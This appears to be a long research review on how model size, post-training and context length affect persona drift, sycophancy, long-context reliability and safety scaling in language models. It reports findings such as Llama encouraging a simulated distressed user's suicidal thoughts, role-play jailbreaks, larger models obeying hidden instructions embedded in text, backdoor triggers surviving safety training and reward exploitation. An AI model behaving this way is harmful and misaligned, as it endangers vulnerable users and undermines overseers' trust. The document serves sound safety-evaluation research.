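*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested persona drift by having two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different instructions. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. Within eight rounds, the tested copy followed its own instructions less well and had begun to follow its partner's. The partner's instructions never appeared in its context, so it must have picked them up from the partner's replies.

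To look for a cause of the drift, Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it fall a little with every new token. They suggest that the user's text causes the drop because it differs more from the system prompt than the model's own text does.

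This evidence is limited because the attention measurements come from one attention head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, while the drift was observed in the 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues also point out that the measurements show only that drift and attention decay occur together.

They also tried raising the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The larger model then followed its instructions better but answered general knowledge questions somewhat less accurately. This shows that extra attention can counteract drift, but it might do so even if something other than a loss of attention had caused the drift. Repeating the system prompt worked better in later turns.

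Attention decay also can't fully explain drift away from the default assistant persona. That persona comes from post-training, and a model can drift from it even when the conversation has no system prompt.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure movement away from the default assistant inside a model. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or jester, under five different instructions per role. It also answered them as itself. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state while it writes. The Assistant Axis is the direction

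v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across the roles).

A model's position along this direction shows how close it is to its default character. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along nearly the same line, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other.

Lu and colleagues then used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to their default persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

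The length of these conversations may have mattered less than their content. The latest user message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift could also reverse. After Qwen accepted the role of a broker of inside information, a series of practical questions brought it back towards the default, and it then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. Long conversations may therefore be risky mainly because they give users time to reach personal or philosophical subjects. An evaluator who pads a prompt with thousands of tokens of code could miss this risk.

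A model's distance from its default persona only roughly predicts harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, its distance from the default after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models close to the default rarely gave any.

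To limit the movement, the researchers used activation capping, which changes the activations h only when the model falls below a chosen position τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. The formula leaves the model's position, h·v, unchanged if it is 7, but adds 3v if it is 2, which raises it to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

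There is less evidence for long conversations. When the researchers replayed a few harmful conversations with the cap on, the models gave safer answers, and Llama recognised that the user was in distress. But the replays kept the users' original messages, and a real person would have reacted to the new replies. The study also can't show how drift changes with size, because its three models come from three different families.

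### Drift during coding sessions

Technical work kept models near their default in those simulated conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models' style changed after real coding sessions. They paused a session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. After the real session, a model might choose Python and explain why, whereas after meaningless filler of the same length it might answer that it had no preferences.

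A judge scored how closely each answer matched the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points compared with the filler. The drop was already present at the first point measured and didn't grow over the session. In a larger test with 57 sessions, it shrank slightly. Other people's sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the history of one conversation.

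The size of the change varied widely, and neither the developer nor whether a model was built for reasoning predicted it. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points, while the larger Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, the most of any model in that round, and GPT-6 barely changed. Neither a rule that larger models drift more nor a rule that they drift less would easily explain both sets of results.

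These scores also depend on the judge. In the larger test, five judges disagreed about whether Claude Sonnet 5 had drifted on average, although they agreed on which models drifted more than others. All 23 models continued a session that Claude had written, so most of them were reacting to another model's style. Stating a favourite language is harmless in itself, but drift caused practical problems when some models ignored an instruction to output a single command or wrote far more than the user had asked for.

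### When the other speaker is also a model

Some of the drift in these studies may come from the conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and represented the meaning and style of each answer as a list of numbers. When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers ended up in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

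Ko and Geiping cite an earlier case from Anthropic. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state.

When two different models debated, their final answers were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. On a scale from 0, where a model ends as it would have with its own copy, to 1, where it ends as its partner would have with the partner's own copy, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Both are small models by their developers' standards, so being small doesn't make a model easy to influence. The figure for nano is weak evidence because it comes from a single partner, GPT-4o mini.

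Choi and colleagues always paired a model with its own copy, so their larger models may have been drifting towards an end state they would not reach with a human user. Li and colleagues' model picked up its partner's style. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same user messages, which is one reason to give their result more weight.

### The comparison still missing

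None of these studies measures drift both towards and away from the default character across one series of model sizes, with the same user messages throughout and harmful requests at each conversation length. Qwen3's six dense models would suit such an experiment. Researchers could run each model through the same conversations twice, once in a harmful role and once with no role, and record which way it drifted, how often it took part instead of answering that it was only an AI, and whether it refused the harmful requests.

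If larger models are better at playing characters, tests on a small proxy model would underestimate how long a larger model stays in a harmful role and how easily it leaves the default assistant persona.

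## Separating the effect of size from the effect of training

Qwen3's six dense models are more alike than most sets of models, but they differ in post-training as well as size. All six learned to predict text from the same collection of about 36 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 32-billion-parameter model then went through four stages of post-training that included reinforcement learning, while the five smaller models learned by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. If persona drift changed gradually from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and then jumped at 32 billion, either the extra parameters or the different post-training could have caused the jump. Comparing only the five distilled models avoids this problem but leaves out the largest size.

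### Post-training can help large models and harm small ones

Larger models' advantage in resisting a user's false claims may depend on their post-training. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families. Most came in pairs: a base version with no post-training and an instruction-tuned version with full post-training.

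Each question offered a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the researchers kept only those the model got right without pressure. They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure. On average, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer changed 55% of answers, while a user who was "very unsure" changed 17%. Details that endorsed neither answer, such as the user being a professor, changed fewer than 1%.

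The study splits resistance into two parts. The margin is how strongly the model prefers the true answer before any pressure:

margin = ln P(true answer) − ln P(false answer).

The push is the amount by which pressure lowers the margin. The answer flips when the push exceeds the margin. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Margin | Push | Margin after pressure | Probability of true answer, before and after |
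|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 88%, 62% |
| Small, instruction-tuned | 3 | 4 | −1 | 95%, 27% |
| Large, instruction-tuned | 8 | 5 | 3 | 99.97%, 95% |

Only the small instruction-tuned model flips to the false answer, although it initially preferred the true answer more strongly than the base model did. The large model's preference shifts the most, but it started with a large enough margin to still favor the true answer. A flip rate alone would not distinguish a model that resists pressure from one that starts with a large margin.

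The next table gives the median changes that De Marez and colleagues measured.

| Comparison | Change in margin | Change in push |
|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-tuned, same size | +10.75 | +2.67 |
| Smallest to largest in a family, base | +2.88 | +0.85 |
| Smallest to largest in a family, instruction-tuned | +7.68 | −1.44 |

Instruction tuning helped mainly by raising the margin. It also raised the push, but the tuned models' margins had almost four times the spread, and the push relative to that spread was not clearly different between tuned and untuned models. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, where safety training raised the intercept without lowering the exponent.

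Instruction tuning cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on identical questions, but the benefit depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that flipped it most often. The tuned version flipped less often in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised this worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 points in the pairs it harmed and lowered it by a median of 9 points in those it helped. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning added less margin and increased the push, even relative to the spread of margins.

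Flip rates fell clearly with size among instruction-tuned models but showed no clear trend among base models, so the apparent effect of size depends on which versions a researcher tests. The larger base model still had the higher margin after pressure in 81% of comparisons, but many of those gains were on answers that would not have flipped anyway or were too small to prevent a flip.

The 7-billion-parameter threshold for the reversal is imprecise. Only two of the six model families switched once from harm to benefit as size grew, while the other four switched back and forth. The paired analysis of margins also used only 87 distinct questions.

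The study used short prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of context length, but its method could. A researcher could measure the margin and the push after a short conversation and after a long one. If the margin shrinks, the long context has weakened the model's preference for the truth before the user objects, and if the push grows, the context has made the model more responsive to the objection. These two problems may need different remedies, and a larger model could have one without the other.

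### The direction can change between releases

Developers change their training methods between model generations, so a size effect found in one generation may not hold in another. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models, although Google doesn't publish their parameter counts. The study tested eight Gemini versions on 350 prompts that invited sycophancy, with or without instructions to resist false claims. A Gemini model scored the 8,830 replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

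| Prompts | Generation | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, with and without instructions | 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| All prompts, with and without instructions | 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| Demands for praise, no instructions | 2.5 | 4.15 | 3.66 |
| Demands for praise, no instructions | 3.0 | 3.19 and 3.29 | 2.64 |

Overall, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 and slightly less so in generation 3.0. Someone who had tested only the older pair would have predicted the wrong order for the newer one. The study can't show why the order reversed, but a change in training is a more plausible explanation than size, since Pro was the larger model both times.

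The reversal may not hold for a chatbot without added instructions, since about two-thirds of the replies behind the overall averages came from models that had them. In the last two rows, which come from a separate breakdown in the study, users demanded praise and the model had no instructions to resist. Pro was more sycophantic there in both generations. (Generation 3.0 had two Pro versions, which the overall average combines.)

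The overall gap in generation 3.0 is also small. Keough reports it as statistically significant, but the same 350 prompts recur throughout the data, and Keough acknowledges that the stated precision is too optimistic. The judge was also one of the two generation 3.0 Pro models, but there is no sign that it favoured its own generation. A DeepSeek model that rescored some of the replies gave lower scores, by about the same amount in every generation.

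### Advertised and usable context

A model can accept more text than it can use well. The same prompt may therefore exceed a small model's usable context but not a large one's, even if both have the same advertised context window.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks, such as finding several facts among distractors, following a chain of variables and picking out the most frequent words. It defined a model's effective length as the longest prompt at which its average score stayed above 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored above 85.6% at that length.

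To isolate the effect of size, one study compared Yi models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, all trained on the same mix of data with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. The 34-billion-parameter model scored much higher than the 6-billion-parameter one on short prompts and lost a smaller share of its accuracy as prompts grew. A safety test at 64,000 tokens would fill 32% of each model's context window but would be harder for the smallest model. If that model failed more often, the cause might be general trouble using long text rather than weaker safety training.

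Larger models do not always handle long contexts better, though. In both RULER and the newer *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a larger Llama 3.1 model does worse than a smaller one at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | RULER, 4K | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | Document questions, 32K | Document questions, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 54.1% | 44.2% |
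| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 88.4% | 66.6% | 69.8% | 42.1% |

Longer context harms both models, but their accuracy curves cross, and the 70-billion-parameter model falls behind the smaller one at the longest length. The smaller model's lead there is only two points on document questions but much larger on RULER. RULER nevertheless gives the larger model an effective length of 64,000 tokens and the smaller one 32,000, so choosing by effective length would mean picking the wrong model for the longest prompts. The full curve of accuracy against length is a better guide.

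Developers still advertise more context than their newer models can use. On the document questions, GLM 4.6 scored 93.3% at 32,000 tokens, 85.8% at 128,000 and only 37.7% at 200,000. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. MiniMax-Text-01, with an advertised window of 4 million tokens, scored 45.0 out of 100, lower than many models with windows of 128,000 tokens. A large loss is not inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on the shortest texts and 71.8 on the longest.

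Training for long contexts can matter as much as doubling a model's size. In the same test, Qwen3-4B scored 40.8 and Qwen3-8B scored 44.3, but a later version of Qwen3-4B with a longer window scored 45.7. The comparison favours the later version, because the researchers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for the other two models and gave those models less room to reason. Even so, it shows that the effect of training can be mistaken for the effect of size.

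*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that lengthening the context window during pretraining at first improved a model's predictions but eventually made them worse. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in how well they predict because their developers chose different training windows.

To account for differences in how much context models can use, a researcher can first test each model on harmless tasks at several prompt lengths and find the longest at which it keeps, say, 95% of its short-prompt accuracy. The safety test can then use prompts at half that limit and at the full limit, as well as prompts with the same number of tokens for every model. Suppose a small model does worse than a large one at 32,000 tokens, but the two do equally well at their own limits. General difficulty with long text would then be a likelier explanation than weaker refusal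 training. The company deploying the small model would still have a problem at 32,000 tokens, but better refusal training might not fix it.

### Thinking can hide a difference in size

Letting a model think before it answers can raise its score about as much as an eightfold increase in size. In *LongBench Pro*, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3 to 40.8 and Qwen3-32B's from 40.3 to 51.1. Comparing the 4B model with thinking to the 32B model without it would therefore show almost no effect of size.

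Thinking can also change how context length affects reliability. In *CL-bench*, more reasoning effort often made little difference with up to 4,000 tokens of context but helped more models as the context grew. This fits the running-sum experiments, in which thinking stopped Qwen3 models' earlier mistakes from leading to new ones. If only the larger of two models thinks, a benefit of thinking in long contexts may be mistaken for an effect of size.

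Prompting a model to reason step by step does not adequately replace training it to think. With such a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score on LongBench Pro fell from 21.1 to 20.1, and Llama 3.1 405B's score rose by only 0.6 points.

### Total and active parameters

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token usually have a design called mixture of experts. It replaces the large block of parameters in each layer of a dense model with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the layer's output as

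y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h),

where h is the numerical representation of the token, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router gives it. The sum covers only the chosen experts. The others do no work on that token but may work on the next one.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token. It has 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than Qwen3-32B, but only 3 billion are active per token, fewer than in Qwen3-4B.

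Whether total or active parameters are the better measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size depends on the task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained series of these models that varied both counts. Memorisation improved with total parameters. Among models that predicted text equally well, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. If this carries over to reliability, total parameters may better predict whether a model knows that a user's claim is false, and active parameters may better predict whether it can work through a long argument. Nobody has tested whether this applies to the effect of context length.

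Whether a trend with model size appears can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. In Prasad's study of long conversations, sycophancy rose in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but showed no clear change in DeepSeek V3.1. By active parameters (about 37 billion), DeepSeek falls between the other two, so the results show no consistent trend with size. By total parameters, it is by far the largest of the three, and the results suggest that sycophancy doesn't rise in very large models. Researchers should plot the results against both counts and be suspicious of a trend that appears in only one.

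### Why one family is not enough

Even when a trend has the same direction in every model family, its strength can differ. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured how the error of a detector for false statements fell as the model it monitored grew. Each doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3.

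For other behaviours, even the direction of the effect of size varies between model families. The study of document questions also included questions about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and measured how often models invented an answer. At 32,000 tokens, with each model at its best setting, the rate was 40.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 49.5% for 70B and 26.5% for 405B. In Qwen2.5, it was 25.6% at 14 billion parameters and 21.4% at both 32 and 72 billion. Comparing only the two smaller Llama models would suggest that invention gets worse with size, even though the largest Llama model had the lowest rate of the three.

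### A checklist for comparing sizes

Checking all of this is feasible for open models. Five sizes, five context lengths and three versions of each model (base, post-trained with thinking off, and post-trained with thinking on) make 75 combinations per family. Two families with 600 prompts per combination would require 90,000 trials, only slightly more than in Prasad's inexpensive study, though thinking and longer prompts would cost more.

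- **Same recipe.** Check the developer's technical report for differences in training data, post-training method and training window. If one size had different training, repeat the analysis without it. For mixture-of-experts models, record both parameter counts.
- **Base and post-trained versions.** Test both at every size, in the same prompt format where possible. If the trend appears only after post-training, don't expect it to hold for a model with different post-training, including the next release in the same series.
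- **Thinking on and off.** Use the same setting at every size, then repeat the test with the other. If a model can't think or can't stop thinking, compare it only with models in the same mode.
- **Lengths scaled to usable context.** Run each model at equal token counts and at equal shares of its own usable length, with harmless tasks alongside the safety test.
- **More than one family.** Estimate the trend separately in each family before averaging. If the families disagree on direction, an average would describe none of them, and the large model's own family is the better guide.

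## Extrapolating from small models to a large one

Measurements at several model sizes and context lengths can help predict how reliable a larger model will be. A researcher fits a formula to the results from smaller models, then uses it to predict the failure rates of the largest model they can test before testing it. If the prediction is wrong, they have little reason to trust the formula for even larger models.

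### Fitting size and length together

The formula has to let the effect of context length change with model size. A simple one gives the logarithm of the odds of failure:

ln(F / (1 − F)) = β₀ + β₁n + β₂ℓ + β₃nℓ.

Here n and ℓ count doublings from a reference size and a reference length. If the references are 1 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model has n = 3 and a 32,000-token prompt has ℓ = 5. (An empty prompt has no logarithm, so it needs a separate comparison.) The data determine four coefficients:

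- β₀ is the log-odds of failure at the reference size and length.
- β₁ is the change in log-odds with each doubling of size, at the reference length.
- β₂ is the change with each doubling of length, at the reference size.
- β₃ is the interaction, the amount by which each doubling of size changes the effect of doubling the length.

Doubling the length therefore changes a model's log-odds of failure by β₂ + β₃n. The next table uses the invented coefficients β₀ = −1, β₁ = −0.3, β₂ = −0.12 and β₃ = 0.04.

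| Model size | Failure rate, 1,000 tokens | Failure rate, 32,000 tokens | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.55 |
| 8B | 13.0% | 13.0% | 1.0 |
| 64B | 5.7% | 10.0% | 1.8 |

The context effect changes sign at n = −β₂/β₃, which is 3 doublings, or 8 billion parameters. The ranking of the models reverses at ℓ = −β₁/β₃, which is 7.5 doublings, or about 181,000 tokens. Beyond that length, larger models fail more often than smaller ones.

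Without the interaction term, the odds ratio would be the same for every model size. A researcher who had tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters would then conclude that long contexts reduce failures, and wrongly expect the same for the 64-billion-parameter model.

Both turning points are ratios, so a small error in β₃ can change them a lot. If β₃ were 0.03 instead of 0.04, the sign reversal would move from 8 to 16 billion parameters and the crossing from 181,000 to about a million tokens. The researcher should therefore report a range for each turning point along with the best estimate.

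The formula also makes the curves for every pair of models cross at the same length, so it is wrong if some pairs clearly cross at 10,000 tokens and others at 100,000. It can't represent a dip and recovery like the one in the fact-checking study either. Adding squared terms in n and ℓ allows such curves, but estimating each new term requires data from more sizes or lengths.

### Predicting the largest model before testing it

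Suppose a researcher has five sizes from one series and wants to know about a model larger than all of them. They can proceed in this order:

1. Test every size except the largest at each context length, using the same questions throughout.
2. Fit the formula to those results, with a separate term for each question's difficulty.
3. Write down the predicted failure rate of the largest model at each length, with a 95% prediction interval, and say what result would count as a failed prediction.
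4. Test the largest model and compare.
5. If the prediction holds, refit the formula with all five sizes and extend it to the target model.

The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that the largest model will have the same odds ratio as the second largest. If the prediction fails, the researcher can try another formula, but they need a new model to test it on because they have already seen the result for the old one. If they intend to extrapolate to longer prompts, they should also hold back the longest context length in the same way.

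A few model sizes give only a rough slope, even if the measurements at each size are good. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) calculated how much the results can scatter around the fitted line if researchers want to estimate the trend's exponent to within ±0.1. The typical scatter can be at most about 11% with five sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, and about 16% with seven sizes over the same range.

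### A published formula that cannot reverse

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a joint formula to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They put up to 511 worked examples in each prompt and measured performance on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. For prompts that fit in the context window, the formula is

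performance = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(L/L₀)^β)],

where C is the computing power used in training, L is the prompt length, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. Both brackets rise towards 1, so performance improves with more training and more context until the benefit levels off.

The formula fitted well, with average errors of 1.0 points on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. It also predicted Llama 2 70B's scores to within about 3 points on all three tasks, although that model was not used in the fitting. It was less reliable for other families. Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points above its prediction on common sense, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 10 points below.

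A good prediction for Llama 2 70B doesn't show that the formula would suit a safety test. The second bracket always rises with L and multiplies performance by the same factor at every model size. The formula therefore can't predict that longer context helps at one size and hurts at another, even if that happens in the data. The joint law for many-shot prompts had a similar limitation, because its separate terms for examples and size prevented the curves for different model sizes from crossing.

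In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) argues that the benefit of better context can vary with model size. Qiu expects careful selection and summarising of text to matter less as models improve, but expects access to current information, such as the latest version of a program, to remain valuable. This is a position paper with no experiments, but its prediction is testable, and a formula would need an interaction term to represent it.

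### How a good fit can mislead

A formula can match every model tested and still give the wrong direction for a larger one. The contextual entrainment measured by Kukreja and colleagues provides an illustration, because false claims raised the wrong answer's score less in larger models, while random words raised their own score more. If x is a model's size divided by that of the smallest model tested (111 million parameters), curves that start from the smallest model's measured values and use the fitted exponents are

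false claim: 9.69 × x^(−0.33)

random word: 0.82 × x^(0.217).

Suppose a prompt contains both kinds of text and their effects add up. Nobody tested such mixed contexts, so the sum is only an illustration. The last column of the table shows the result of fitting a single power law to the sum alone at the seven sizes tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

| Model size | False claim | Random word | Sum | Single power law |
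|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 9.7 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| 1.3B | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 13B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 22B | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 70B | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 405B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The sum falls across the range up to 13 billion parameters, reaches its minimum near 22 billion and then rises. The single power law fits the seven sizes very well, with an R² of 0.96 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect fit). But it predicts that the problem will keep shrinking, and at 405 billion parameters its prediction is less than half the sum.

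The minimum could lie anywhere from about 5 to 400 billion parameters if the exponents vary within their 95% confidence intervals. The measured values are also less regular than the curves. Added in the same way, they are lowest at 2.7 billion parameters (4.2), then 4.7 at 6.7 billion and 4.3 at 13 billion. The rise after 2.7 billion may be noise, and a researcher could easily dismiss it as such.

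Plotting each kind of context separately would have revealed the problem, because one curve already rises within the tested range. Evaluators who combine several kinds of failure in one score should therefore fit each kind separately and then add the predictions.

Canale proves that this error always has the same direction when a total is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients:

F(N) = a₁N^(α₁) + a₂N^(α₂) + …

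On logarithmic axes, the slope of F is the average of its terms' exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with higher exponents take up a larger share, so the average can only rise. Its rate of increase with ln N equals the weighted variance of the exponents. In the entrainment example, the slope is −0.29 at 111 million parameters, −0.04 at 13 billion and +0.15 at 405 billion. A single power law fitted to the smaller sizes therefore underestimates the total at every larger size.

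The proof doesn't apply to every kind of failure. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't follow a rising power law indefinitely, and some failures disappear once a model is large enough. In those cases, a fit to small models can overestimate a large model's failure rate.

### Inverse scaling and its partial reversal

In inverse scaling, larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest of three tiers, partly because no task clearly showed serious real-world consequences. The models covered about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

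McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling:

- **Strong priors.** Asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder".
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** Larger models more often rejected a valid form of argument that people also find difficult.
- **An easier task in the way.** Asked what a beagle is not, larger models tended to choose "dog", as if the word "not" were missing.
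- **Misleading examples.** If every example of a good bet also happened to win, larger models judged a new bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

A fit to these results would have predicted that even larger models would do worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested that prediction soon after the contest in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, using PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on six was U-shaped, falling with size and then rising again, and performance on the remaining task improved with size.

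They suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that distracts from it. In this explanation, medium-sized models learn the easier task and so consistently give wrong answers, while the largest can ignore it and do the real task. The smallest PaLM model had also received very little training, so the left side of each U-shaped curve may not be due to size alone.

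The recovery was only partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the argument that had misled earlier models, but did worse than every GPT-3 model at changing the ending of a famous phrase.

When Wei and colleagues added one solved problem to each prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed inverse scaling. The trend became U-shaped on three tasks and flat on the fourth, and the largest model improved on all four. A trend measured with one kind of prompt may therefore not hold with another, even if the context is only slightly longer.

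McKenzie and colleagues tested up to 72 examples in three model series and found better trends on most tasks. But on a task that asked models to repeat text without correcting its mistakes, accuracy first improved with more examples and then fell at the two highest numbers of examples. On the questions containing "not", examples worsened the performance of the larger models in Anthropic's series. A test of small models could miss this kind of size-dependent context effect.

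One task went wrong in the opposite direction. The model had to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, such as a request to list the seven dwarves. The smallest models couldn't do the task, and performance improved as they grew. Above roughly 10²¹ operations of training compute, it declined in every series, because the larger models had begun to follow the hidden instructions. An evaluator who had stopped near the peak would have predicted that larger models would be safer. (The measure here was the probability of the right continuation, so part of the decline could reflect growing confidence in wrong answers.)

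Canale's theorem could describe the hidden-instruction task, where the problem shrank and then grew, but not the U-shaped tasks, where it grew and then shrank. A researcher who has only the small models usually can't tell which pattern larger models will follow.

### Does making a model safe get harder with size?

Different safety problems also change with size in different directions. Canale's review of published results shows the variety. The table condenses it.

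| Risk | Worse with size | Better with size | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Many-shot attacks need fewer examples | Models trained on human feedback become harder to attack, 2.7B–52B | No link with size within families, 7B–70B |
| Poisoned or harmful training data | Larger models more susceptible, 1.5B–72B | – | Several studies find models fragile but report no size trend |
| Sycophancy | Increases in models up to 540B | Image models rely less on shortcuts in the text, 7B–72B | Common in assistants generally |
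| Truthfulness | Largest models without post-training least truthful | Confidence matches accuracy better | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
| Deception and hidden triggers | Hidden triggers best survive safety training in the largest models | Deception missed by a lie detector falls from 34% to 14%, 1B–405B | – |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | More capable agents often do it more | A 6.9B model does it less than a 1B model | Little difference between two sizes |
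| Ability lost through safety training | – | A loss below about 10B becomes a gain at 13B and 52B | No size trend on one test |

Most of these comparisons use only two to five model sizes from one family. They also measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single rule about size and safety. The three results in the jailbreak row, for example, could all be right, because they cover different attacks and models.

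Canale proposes measuring how much work it takes to correct each problem. The alignment burden, B, is the amount of training needed to bring a failure below a fixed target, and the hypothesis is that

B(N) = a × N^α.

The computing power needed for correction grows more slowly than model size N if α is below 1, and faster if α is above 1. Each training example takes computing power in proportion to N, so α = 1 means that large and small models need the same number of examples.

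To measure α, Canale used the same method to train a small add-on for each of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and no post-training. The failures were agreement with a persona's stated view, false answers, and risky dispositions such as seeking power. All the tests used short, two-choice questions. The intervals in the table account for the study estimating several exponents at once.

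| Failure to correct | α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Correcting sycophancy in a model ten times larger could take about 3 to 19 times as much computing power. The best estimate of the scaling exponent is below 1, but the interval is too wide to show whether the computing power needed grows more slowly or more quickly than model size.

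The sycophancy result also shows how one unlucky run can distort a held-out comparison. The study originally planned only one run at 72 billion parameters, and that run needed far more examples than the runs at 14 and 32 billion. This implied an exponent of 4.1 between the two largest sizes. Canale then added two runs at 72 billion, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, as Canale had expected from the smaller models. The overall exponent fell to 0.83 but is still undetermined.

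A favourable exponent over the whole range can also hide a less favourable trend among the largest models. For false answers, α rises from −0.05 to 0.63 when the fit includes only models with at least 7 billion parameters, although its interval is wide (0.07 to 1.19). Part of the apparent advantage of larger models comes from their lower starting rates. Before correction, the false-answer rate was 53% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest, against a target of 10%. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined.

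Sycophancy before correction increased with model size, from 61% to 96% agreement with the persona. Yet correcting the largest model took no more examples than correcting some much smaller ones. A trend in how often models fail therefore doesn't predict how hard they are to correct.

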